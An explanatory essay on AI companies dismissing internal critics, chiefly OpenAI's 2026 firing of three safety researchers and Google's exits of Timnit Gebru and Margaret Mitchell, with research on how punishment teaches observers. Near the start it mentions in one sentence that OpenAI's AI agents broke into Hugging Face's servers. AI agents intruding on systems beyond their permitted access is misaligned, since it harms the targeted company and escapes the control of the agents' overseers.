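# Dismissals of internal critics at AI companies and what they tell the staff who remain

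## How a dismissal teaches the staff who remain

Since 2020, AI companies have several times dismissed internal critics or parted with them on bad terms. Internal critics are employees who object, inside or outside official channels, to their own company's research, products, contracts or safety practices. The cases run from Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 to OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team in autumn 2026.

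OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that tests companies' models or examines their safety practices. OpenAI had brought in METR after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI gave no specifics and did not connect the firings with METR. The three published a letter to answer the "various versions of events" circulating among their former colleagues. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan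 (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

A colleague who knew none of the particulars had to decide whether three people had broken a sensible rule, or whether the company had punished them for pressing a safety concern or for being too open with an outsider. Every dismissal of an internal critic leaves the remaining staff with a similar question. What can they reasonably infer about dissent, disclosure and the limits of acceptable criticism, and do they become quieter as a result?

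### Excommunication

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, held that employees learn a company's culture mainly by watching what its leaders do. One of the six primary ways he listed in which leaders pass on their assumptions is by choosing whom to recruit, promote and "excommunicate", by which he meant firing people or moving them to visibly less important jobs. He described hiring as one of the subtlest yet most potent ways of doing this, and added that promotions, early retirements and removals reinforce the assumptions further. He ranked all six above formal statements of philosophy, which in his view cover only the small part of a culture that leaders find useful to publish. Staff attend to "what really happens", including the removal of a colleague they know. On this view, if a written policy welcomes disagreement but a dismissal looks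 like a penalty for it, staff will learn from the dismissal.

Staff interpret a removal in light of their company's usual practice. Schein observed that people at the computer maker DEC isolated colleagues who could not argue for their own ideas, while those at the chemical company Ciba-Geigy isolated people who seemed not to care about the company or its senior management. Both companies fired people only for dishonesty or immoral behaviour, so a firing there would have suggested wrongdoing. Staff can also misread their leaders. When DEC's founder, Ken Olsen, asked who would want a computer in their home, he meant one that would control everything in the house, but people retold the remark as proof that he had overlooked the personal computer. Schein concluded that leaders have no choice about whether to communicate, "only about how much to manage what they communicate". He drew on his own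 observation of a handful of companies, so his account is more useful for describing how staff learn than for measuring how much they learn.

### Punishment and its observers

The management scholar Linda Treviño argued in 1992 that punishment at work is a social event, with an audience that judges whether it was fair. Her definition of punishment, which Treviño and Weaver later used, covers any negative consequence that a manager applies to a subordinate and any positive one that the manager withdraws. It ranges from a verbal reprimand to termination.

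*The Effects of Punishment on Observers* (Peterson, 2012) sets out a model in which punishing an employee affects observers in two ways. The first is social learning. People become less likely to do something after seeing a co-worker punished for it, and more likely to try misconduct after seeing others profit from it unpunished. The second is through judgements of justice. Observers judge whether the person was responsible and deserved a penalty, whether the penalty was proportionate, and whether the manager followed a fair process. These judgements shape their emotions, their attitude to the employer and their later conduct.

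The two routes can lead to different results when the person punished is a critic. An employee may think a dismissal thoroughly unjust and still learn from it to keep quiet. This is partly because misconduct, as Treviño defines it, is behaviour that falls short of the punisher's standards. Colleagues may hold other standards, and often will in a dispute over safety. A researcher may consider it part of the job to do what a manager regards as a breach of confidence.

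People who see someone punished harshly sometimes approve. Treviño and Ball (1992), in *The Social Implications of Punishing Unethical Behavior*, compared observers' reactions to lighter and heavier penalties. Only the harshest penalty changed what observers expected to follow from unethical behaviour, and they generally judged it the most just. Peterson cites a 1998 study by Niehoff, Paul and Bunch in which people also rated a manager's response as fairer when it was severe. However, he also cites interviews by Atwater and colleagues, published in 2001, in which observers saw some good come of punishment but were also likely to lose respect for the manager and call the penalty unfair. Treviño and Ball's result concerns punishment for unethical behaviour, and most disputes about dismissed critics are over whether there was any, so the result applies only to colleagues who already believe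 the company.

Colleagues who do not believe the company's explanation for a dismissal may say nothing. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, gave the name "organisational silence" to employees' shared habit of withholding concerns from those in charge. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they traced it to two beliefs, that speaking up brings repercussions and that it changes nothing. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. A critic's dismissal can reinforce the first belief, and it can also reinforce the second if the practice the critic objected to continues.

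A company may properly want a dismissal to deter staff from sending trade secrets to reporters. But a dismissal has a chilling effect when people hold back speech that the law or the company's own rules permit, because they fear punishment. The three former OpenAI employees alleged such an effect when they wrote that communications about their firing had made current staff "afraid to speak". They were one side in a dispute, though they were in a position to hear from former colleagues.

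### Dissent, disclosure and tone

"Be careful" is too vague to act on. An employee who watches a critic leave may draw a lesson about any of three things.

A dismissal may teach the remaining staff about dissent, disclosure or tone. The lesson about dissent is the broadest, because it concerns whether they may object at all. Someone who concludes that they may not will stop raising problems even with their own manager, and the company loses warnings that it could have had in private. The lesson about disclosure concerns whom they may speak to, such as a manager, a company-wide message board, the board of directors, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a journalist. Whistleblower statutes protect reports to only some of these. The lesson about tone concerns how they may object. An employee may decide that the objection was acceptable and that the critic's mistake was to make it angrily, in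 front of too many people, or with an ultimatum.

Staff could draw more than one lesson from the OpenAI case. If they take the company's statement at its word, the lesson is only to follow the procedures for sensitive information. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, told remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Her warning covers dissent as well as disclosure, and a much wider range of disclosure than the company's statement does. Korbak's account is harder to interpret. If the problem was how he communicated with METR, it might have been what he shared or how he put it, and he said that talking to METR was his job. A colleague who also deals with evaluators cannot tell from this which of their own habits to change, so the cautious course is to change all of them. A company that means to enforce a rule about documents can therefore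 end up discouraging objections.

### At-will employment, unvested equity and unpublished reasons

US employment law does little to help staff work out which lesson applies. Most US employees work at will, which means the employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids that particular reason. The law forbids dismissing someone because of their race, for example. It also forbids retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern or making a disclosure, but only where a statute or a court-made rule protects what the employee said. The at-will rule is part of the Labor Code in California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A company therefore doesn't have to hold a hearing or prove misconduct before dismissing someone, and a court or an arbitrator examines the reason only if the former employee brings a claim.

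Employees often have a lot of money at stake. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares or rights to shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in instalments, commonly over four years. Employees who leave early normally forfeit whatever has not vested. An engineer with a $2 million grant who loses the job after two years would forfeit $1 million, or more if the shares had risen. The threat is largest for recent hires at fast-growing companies.

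Employers seldom say publicly why they dismissed someone, for motives both good and bad. A public accusation may bring a defamation suit, and it commits the company to a version of events that the former employee's lawyer can check against emails and logs. The dismissed person also has some claim to privacy, and a full explanation of an information breach might disclose the information again. Managers interviewed for *Punishment from the manager's perspective* (Butterfield, Treviño and Ball, 1996) were well aware that punishment affects far more people than the person punished. Yet later research that Peterson reviews suggests that managers judging whether they punished fairly give more weight to privacy and consistency than to what observers might learn. Peterson suggests that the risk of legal action helps keep their attention on the person being punished.

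So staff usually have only the stated reason, which is the one the company gives to the employee, the workforce or the public. The critic may call it a pretext, meaning that it hides the real reason. The three researchers did so, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and OpenAI denied it. A company has cause to say little whether its stated reason is sound or a pretext, so silence about the details is weak evidence for either.

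### An illustrative calculation

The example that follows is illustrative, and its figures describe no real company. An employee thinks it 20% likely that her company punishes safety dissent. Then a colleague who had criticised the company's safety testing loses his job for "mishandling information". She reckons that a critic has a 15% chance of such a dismissal if the company punishes dissent. If it does not, she puts the chance at 3%, since critics do sometimes break information rules. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her new belief:

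(0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.03) = 0.030 / 0.054 ≈ 56%

The dismissal was five times as likely under the darker hypothesis, so it raised her odds on that hypothesis from 1:4 to 5:4. She has not called anyone a liar, and she still thinks it quite possible that the colleague broke the rules.

Suppose she has a safety concern of her own and $1 million in unvested equity, and the same 15% and 3% would apply to her if she raised it. Before the dismissal, her chance of losing the job was 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.03, or 5.4%, an expected loss of $54,000. Afterwards it is 0.56 × 0.15 + 0.44 × 0.03, or about 9.7%, an expected loss of about $97,000. If a silent employee also faces a 3% chance of dismissal, speaking up used to add $24,000 to her expected loss and now adds about $67,000, nearly three times as much.

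Colleagues who see the same event can reasonably disagree with her. Someone who began at 5% would end at 21%, roughly where her own estimate started. A second, unrelated dismissal of the same kind would raise her estimate from 56% to 86%.

Strong evidence of misconduct can keep her belief from rising. Suppose the company shows staff dated logs of confidential files going to the critic's private account, and an outside investigator confirms them. Suppose also that the 15% consists of 3 points for critics who really did break the rules, the same rate as at a tolerant company, and 12 points for pretexts. If only real misconduct could produce such evidence, the 12 points drop out, and what she has seen is 3% likely under either hypothesis. Her belief then stays at 20% and her expected loss at $54,000. If one pretext in ten could produce equally convincing logs, her belief rises only to about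 26%.

Even when a company proves that a critic broke a rule, it may have had another motive for the dismissal. A company that wanted to be rid of its critics could search their records for real lapses that it forgives in everyone else. If, for that reason, genuine breaches made up 9 of the 15 points, her belief would rise to 43% even with flawless logs. To lower it again, she would need to know how the company had treated other people who did the same thing.

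Employees don't reason with explicit numbers, and the 15% and 3% are guesses that would be hard to defend. The arithmetic is useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people who argue over whether a dismissal was "really" about safety usually started with different beliefs, or disagree about how often an innocent company would have done the same.

### Five questions for each case

The facts needed to settle such an argument are rarely all public, but five questions cover most of the evidence staff had.

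- What did the employee criticise? The closer the subject is to a colleague's own work, the more the case bears on what that colleague may safely object to.
- Through which channel did the criticism travel? A memo to a manager and a message to a reporter carry different lessons, even when the words are identical.
- What reason did the company state? It matters whether the employee, the workforce and the public all heard the same one.
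- What evidence did either side show, and could anyone outside the dispute check it?
- What did leaders tell the staff who remained, and in particular, did they say which kinds of criticism were still welcome?

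## Timnit Gebru's exit from Google, December 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2 December 2020, when the company ended her employment during a dispute over a research paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The press obtained emails from both sides within days, so colleagues and outsiders could check much of what they claimed.

### The Ethical AI team and its paper

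Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and studied electrical engineering at Stanford. She designed audio circuits at Apple, then took a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that guesses people's gender from photographs. The software was nearly perfect on white men but misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. One of the products came from Microsoft, where Gebru then worked. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a product manager there questioned her about the study, but nothing worse followed. Microsoft's research lab, which the company kept fairly separate from its business, promoted a newspaper article about the study on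 its homepage.

Gebru joined Google in September 2018. Margaret Mitchell, who had formed the Ethical AI team there in late 2017, persuaded her to co-lead it. The team's dozen or so members, who included social scientists as well as engineers, studied the harms AI can do and advised product teams. They devised "model cards", short documents that describe how well a model works and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. Gmail stopped using gendered pronouns in its suggested replies after the team raised the issue with an engineer. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for media customers it had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use. So before the dispute, Google had accepted internal criticism that probably cost it sales.

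The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru messaged Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. These programs learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to interpret or produce language. Bender hadn't, and suggested that they write something together. They wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with one of Bender's students, Mitchell and three other members of the Google team. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the title likens the models to a parrot that repeats words without knowing what they mean. The subject mattered a great deal to Google, which by late 2020 was using such a model, BERT, on nearly all English-language searches, according to CNN's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*.

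Gebru and her co-authors used earlier research, rather than experiments of their own, to argue against building ever larger language models without more thought. MIT Technology Review summarised a draft of their paper in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. They cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that a single training run of BERT produced about 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. For a much more elaborate procedure, in which software searches for the best model design, the estimate was 626,155 pounds. Gebru and her co-authors added that the benefits of such models go mostly to wealthy organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.

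"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" traced bias in language models to the text they are trained on. Developers collect whatever they can from the internet, including racist and sexist language. People and countries with little presence online are underrepresented in the data, and a model trained on old text will miss new usage, such as the vocabulary that the MeToo movement tried to establish. Because nobody can properly check collections of this size, the paper called a method that relies on data sets "too large to document" inherently risky.

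"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the models manipulate language without understanding it, and that people readily mistake fluent text for meaningful text. Someone could exploit that to spread misinformation, and errors can do harm without anyone intending it. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and the police arrested him. The paper also argued that spending on larger models took money away from systems that might understand language, or that could learn from smaller, better-chosen data.

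Other researchers had already made many of these points. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, noted that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and environmental harm, although GPT-3 was then the company's only commercial product. Mitchell expected readers to find the Stochastic Parrots paper boring. The paper's contents alone therefore make Google's reaction hard to explain. Kahn suggests that a very large corporation may dislike paying people to criticise its technology in public, even when the criticism is familiar.

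### From approval to exit

Simonite reconstructed most of the sequence from interviews, emails and Gebru's notes. The dates of the internal review come from Vice.

- 7 October 2020: Gebru submitted the paper for Google's internal review. It received approval the next day, and the authors sent it to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic conference that Gebru had helped to found.
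- 19 November: Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, summoned Gebru to a video meeting at about two and a half hours' notice. She told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.
- 26 November: Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, read her a document listing the paper's supposed flaws. Kacholia had told him not to send it to her.
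- 27 November: Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply that asked how the authors might revise the paper.
- 30 November: Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.
- 1 December: Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure that her team would not suffer too much. The other went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab to which her team belonged.
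- 2 December: Kacholia replied that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Gebru, who was on holiday, first heard of it from a member of her team, who messaged her: "You resigned??"
- 3 December: Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, emailed his staff with the company's account.

Dean had known about the paper since October, when Gebru told him of the draft in reply to a glowing annual review he had written of her. He answered that it was not his area but that he would learn from reading it. She had also told Google's communications department about the paper.

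### Dean's objections to the paper

In his email to staff, reproduced in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Dean gave two reasons for blocking publication. The authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. Reviewers from across the company had also found that it "ignored too much relevant research", particularly work on making large models more efficient and less biased.

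The dates support what Dean wrote about the short notice, but Google seems to have rarely enforced the two-week rule. CNN reported that Gebru's team examined 140 recent papers and found that Google had approved most of them within a day of submission. According to a letter published by Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of activist employees, and reported by Vice, 41% of approvals came after the deadline. These figures come from Gebru's colleagues and supporters, and nobody outside Google could check them, but Dean gave no figures on how often other researchers had met the requirement. The missed notice period also doesn't explain why Google waited six weeks after approving the paper to object, or why the remedy was to withdraw the paper.

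The complaint about missing research has some substance. Simonite found that one of the paper's eight sections did not cite newer work on energy-efficient models. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink models, cut their computing costs and measure their bias. It argued that these efforts did not go far enough. Bender said she was open to adding references, the usual way to fix such a gap. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for "the quality of the literature review". The FAccT reviewers later accepted the paper.

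Dean's best answer is that a company may set a higher standard than a conference does for work that carries its name. That would explain the choice Kacholia offered, since the other authors could still publish the same paper with the same gaps if the Google authors removed their names. It leaves the secrecy around the feedback unexplained. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document Bengio read to her proposed no specific edits, but contained a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems described. Google said managers feared she would spread detailed feedback around the company. Her email to the mailing list gave them some grounds for that fear, although she wrote it after they had withheld the feedback.

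Some Google employees suspected a commercial motive. One who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others thought rival teams working on responsible AI, which had closer ties to the product divisions, felt that Gebru's group was intruding on their work. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why.

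The objections to the paper had some basis, but they seem a weak explanation for what Google did. If the figures on the 140 papers are roughly right, Google held this paper to a rule it usually didn't enforce, which suggests pretext.

### The conditions and the email to colleagues

Dean told staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying at Google, including that she be told everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback. Platformer published her email to the mailing list but not the one with the conditions, which the public knows only from descriptions. The descriptions agree that she asked for an account of the review and said she would leave if Google refused. She told CNN that she had also asked for meetings with Dean and another executive about the treatment of researchers. "Ultimatum" is a fair word for such an email, but Dean did not tell staff that she had offered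 in return to take her name off the paper, which was part of what Google had asked for.

Gebru's email to Brain Women and Allies was as much about diversity as about the paper. Two colleagues had been writing a document about how few women Google Research had hired that year, about 14% of new staff by Gebru's figure. Gebru told the group to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that leaders faced no consequences for missing their diversity targets, and that people who spoke up for under-represented groups only made their own lives worse. She described the order to retract the paper as silencing, and mentioned that she and a colleague had once hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google. She advised her readers to focus on holding leaders accountable and to consider outside pressure, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus.

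Dean told staff that Gebru's email had asked hundreds of them "to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). His description had some basis but was broader than what she wrote. She had dismissed the targets, mentoring schemes and discussions as pointless, but her practical advice was to stop writing documents and put pressure on leaders instead.

Google's statements do not settle whether Gebru lost her job over the paper, the email or both. Dean's message to staff discussed the paper and the conditions Gebru had set, and said she had resigned. Kacholia, in her reply to Gebru, gave the email to the list as the reason for ending her employment early. She wrote that parts of it reflected behaviour "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) also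 reported this. Gebru tweeted that Dean had fired her for that email. Staff who relied on Dean's message would not have learned that Google had given her this reason.

Some evidence suggests that writing the paper was not enough to end a career at Google. Four of Gebru's colleagues on the team had also written it, and none of them lost their jobs that December. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, but on different stated grounds. Criticising Google's record on women had not been enough before, either. Two months after she arrived, Gebru complained on the same mailing list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior posts. Dean and a human resources representative called her to a short meeting, and after further talks with Dean she received a promotion.

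In December 2020, for the first time, Gebru both refused an order unless Google met her terms and, on the same day, told a large group of colleagues that the company's diversity work was futile. Her relations with management were already poor. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* drew on more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers, who described at least two years of disputes over how Google handled harassment, racism and sexism. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided certain topics for fear of an argument. Gebru did not deny that one such argument had become heated, but thought it had done some good. When MIT Technology Review (2020) asked whether the paper was the real cause, she said she was still trying to work out what had happened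 and doubted that it was only the paper.

### Resigned or fired

Gebru had made a conditional offer to leave Google later, and Google used it to remove her at once. Her statement that she never offered to resign is not quite right. The Los Angeles Times reported, from an interview with her on 3 December, that she had told Kacholia she would plan to resign after a transition period unless they discussed the paper further. Google's claim that it simply accepted her resignation is less convincing. Dean himself said she had written that she would "work on an end date", so there was no date yet for Google to accept. Kacholia's email reads, as SheThePeople quoted it from Gebru, "we are accepting your resignation", but the company chose the day, cut off her access to her work account while she was away, and cited misconduct as the reason for hurrying. Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation.

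Vice argued that California law treats a resignation as a firing when the worker gives notice with an end date and the employer ends the job immediately. Gebru had not named a date, so the rule would fit her case only loosely.

Whether Gebru had resigned or been fired mattered to her colleagues because it affected what they should learn from her exit. If she had resigned, the lesson was only that an employee who threatens to leave should expect the company to agree. If Google had fired her, it had punished a critic, and the staff needed to know for which criticism. Calling her exit a resignation also spared Google from having to justify a punishment. It could regret losing a respected researcher and still tell everyone else to carry on as before, as Dean did in his email. In June 2021, when five Democratic senators urged Google to commission a racial equity audit, the company still maintained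 that it had accepted a resignation, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*.

### The petition and Pichai's memo

Gebru's supporters published an open letter late on 3 December that called her exit a "retaliatory firing" and accused Google of research censorship. They asked Dean and the others involved to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and to commit Google Research to academic freedom. More than 1,400 people had signed by the middle of the next morning, according to *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020).

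| Date | Google staff | Other signatories | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2020 | nearly 600 | about 800 | Kahn |
| 9 December 2020 | over 2,200 | about 3,100 | Kahn |
| 15 December 2020 | over 2,600 | 4,300 | MIT Technology Review |
| Second week of March 2021 | nearly 2,700 | over 4,300 | CNN |

Almost everyone who signed did so within two weeks. The staff who signed made up about 2% of the roughly 135,000 people then employed by Alphabet, Google's parent company. That is a small share, but a large number of people to accuse their employer of retaliation under their own names.

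Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a memo to all staff on 9 December that the reaction to Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some people "to question their place at Google". He apologised for that, promised a review of the circumstances and accepted responsibility for restoring trust, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). He also wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman with immense talent had left "unhappily". He called the exit neither a firing nor a resignation, according to CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar*. Gebru replied that Pichai was sorry for how things had played out, not for what Google had done to her. Pichai had apologised for the effect on staff but had not told them whether the decision was wrong, so they didn't know whether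 the company would do the same again.

A week later the remaining members of the Ethical AI team sent Pichai their own demands. They wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job than the one she had lost, Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her, and Kacholia to have no further authority over them. "We have lost trust in her as a leader", they wrote (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*). They also insisted that their research be free to contest the company's "immediate revenue agendas", which was the issue the paper had raised. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help show Google could police itself, and the Democrats' letter suggests she had judged the politics correctly.

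Google finished its review in February 2021. Dean said he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity", and announced changes to its policies on research and on how employees leave.

### What a Google researcher could infer

Staff already had a view of their employer before Gebru left. A year earlier, during a conflict with activist workers, Google had fired four employees for what it called breaches of data security. On the day Gebru left, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, accused Google of spying on employees involved in labour organising and illegally firing two of them, VentureBeat reported.

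A researcher could reasonably infer that approval to publish was no longer final. Executives could reverse it weeks later, on the advice of people whose names the researcher might never learn. The risk was probably greatest for work on language models, because they mattered so much to search. Google never showed Gebru a list of changes that would have satisfied it, so her colleagues could not tell whether it objected to the paper's energy figures, its bleak tone or its mentions of BERT. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, asked three months later, "How are you even supposed to know what kinds of things you can say?" Bender told NPR, in a report carried by Alabama Public Radio, that Google researchers must now be "looking over their shoulder" and wondering when the company would make them retract something.

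Google offered to let the authors keep their jobs if they withdrew the paper or removed the Google employees' names from it, so the remaining staff could not infer that writing a critical paper would get them fired. They were more likely to lose the paper, though someone who fought the decision as hard as Gebru did also risked their job. The chance of losing the paper is still a strong reason to choose a different subject, because a researcher who spends months on work that is never published has less to show at the next promotion.

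Staff could draw different lessons about criticising diversity policy, depending on their position. Kacholia objected to how a manager had written to staff who were not managers, so an ordinary researcher could think that the same words from them would have caused less trouble. They could also note that Gebru had done more than complain, since she told colleagues to stop contributing and suggested that they look for outside pressure. A cautious reader would conclude that they could safely call a programme weak but would be in danger if they urged people to abandon it. Google later decided to consider progress on diversity when it assessed senior executives, which made the lesson even less clear because it went some way towards the accountability that Gebru had asked for.

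Black women at Google had reason to draw a harsher conclusion. They made up 1.6% of its US workforce, and Gebru said she had been the first to work there as a research scientist. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Google employee, told NPR, in a report carried by KAXE (2020), that women of colour at the company were especially shaken. They suspected that Gebru was fired, and fired so quickly, mainly because of her identity and her complaints about diversity. Colleagues who resembled Gebru and had made similar complaints could take less reassurance than a white male researcher from the thought that they would never write such an email. One machine-learning researcher at Google who had followed her work told Simonite that the news felt like a sign that "maybe things aren't going to change so easily".

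Gebru believed that Google meant the dismissal as a message to others not to speak up. If so, it failed at first, since thousands of employees spoke up about the dismissal. But signing a letter with 2,000 colleagues is much safer than criticising a product alone, and there were signs of caution within days. When Bender, who had tenure at a university, gave the draft to MIT Technology Review, she used her own name but asked the magazine not to name her Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions.

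### The paper's claims and Gebru's later work

Bender and a co-author presented the paper at FAccT in March 2021. Two months later, Google announced that it would use language models more in its search engine and voice assistant.

Later evidence on energy partly supports both sides. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the 626,155-pound estimate was about 88 times too high because it had misjudged how the design search worked and what hardware it ran on. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, the kind of progress that Dean said "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ignored. But by Google's own figures, its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Total consumption rose despite the gains in efficiency, which was closer to the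 paper's concern.

The claim that the models do not understand language has become the most disputed. In July 2025 a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, reaching the gold-medal standard. Models have advanced well beyond that since. Nobody could do such work by stitching together remembered phrases, so "parrot" now describes the models' abilities poorly, whatever one takes understanding to mean. The warning that people trust fluent text too readily applies whether or not the models understand language, because a capable model can still state a falsehood in confident prose. Bender has not given up her position. In 2025 she and Hanna, who also left Google, published *The AI Con*, a book attacking the industry's claims.

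Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the perspective of the people and places it is most likely to harm. She told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2022) that after Google fired her, she knew many large technology companies would blacklist her. Few people could have raised the money to start an institute, so a colleague at Google weighing the same risk would have had to plan for a longer job search.

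## Margaret Mitchell's dismissal and Google's new research rules, 2021

Margaret Mitchell stayed at Google after Gebru left and kept criticising the company. She had complained before without losing her job. In 2019 she, Gebru and two colleagues circulated an internal document in which they wrote that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags". She also told Dean that unfair performance reviews had held back her promotion, and after some discussion he let her change supervisors, according to Simonite.

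In December 2020 Mitchell took her criticism outside the company, telling Reuters under her own name that if Google blocked research for reasons unrelated to its quality, it had "a serious problem of censorship". In January she tweeted that a company that kept alienating Black women could either undo the damage or "try to find more Black people to like you", which she called tokenism. She belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which about 200 employees had founded that month. VentureBeat reported that she also wrote to Google that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision".

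### The lockout and the dismissal

Mitchell lost access to Google's network on 19 January 2021. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, quoted a company statement that security systems had locked her out automatically. Google said the systems had detected an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files" (moved them out of the network without permission) and shared them with several outside accounts.

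People inside Google described the same activity to Simonite more sympathetically. They said Mitchell had written a short program to retrieve notes she had kept in her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. She was confident that the sexism and racism she saw at Google had played a part in Gebru's downfall. A source quoted in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) also said that Mitchell was looking for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru.

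Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The company said it had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell tweeted "I'm fired" and told VentureBeat only that she was "confused and hurting". In a press release, her lawyers tied the firing to her "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google".

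These two accounts don't contradict each other, since a real breach need not have been Google's real motive.

### Why collecting evidence can break a data policy

An employee who wants to prove mistreatment needs records, and nearly all of them are on the employer's computers. The employee can lose access to them without warning, as Gebru did when Google closed her account while she was on holiday. Sending copies to a private account or a lawyer would preserve them, but corporate security policies usually forbid this, whatever the purpose, because the company cannot control a file once it leaves the company's systems.

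A script makes a breach more likely because it copies every message that matches a name or keyword, along with any product plans or personal details in the same thread. Some of that material may be what the employee needs, since information about colleagues' pay or reviews helps show that a company treated one person worse than others. "Private data of other employees" could therefore describe a serious invasion of privacy or ordinary evidence in a discrimination complaint.

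US courts have not given employees a general right to collect such evidence. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Company* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a man who had searched his supervisor's office for proof of age discrimination and shown a colleague what he found. Mitchell reportedly searched her own messages, which is much easier to defend than searching a supervisor's office. If she also sent files to outside accounts, that is harder to defend.

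Her colleagues did not have enough detail to judge the breach. "Thousands of files" seems a lot for one person's notes, unless the script also copied whole email threads. Google did not say publicly how many of the files were confidential, or whether the outside accounts belonged to Mitchell, her lawyers or someone not entitled to the files. The company also did not describe how it had treated other employees who set off the same alarm, so staff could not rule out selective punishment.

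The automatic lockout counts somewhat in Google's favour, because file transfers trigger the alarm regardless of what an employee has said about the company. But managers then had a month to decide what to do, and they knew who Mitchell was. Security reasons for a dismissal are also hard for outsiders to test. Google had also cited data security when it dismissed four activist employees in 2019, and OpenAI later gave information-handling reasons for dismissals in 2024 and 2026.

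Staff could still take the case as a warning that documenting a grievance in bulk from a work account might get them fired, even if the grievance was sound. An employee who heeds that warning will have less proof if they later complain.

### The reorganisation and the end of the inquiry

Google dismissed Mitchell at the end of a week in which it had been trying to close the Gebru affair. On Wednesday 17 February, Bloomberg reported that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would take charge of Google's work on responsible AI. The company announced the change to staff on Thursday. On Friday, Dean told them that the inquiry into Gebru's exit was over, apologised for how the company had handled her departure and set out new policies. News of Mitchell's dismissal came a few hours later.

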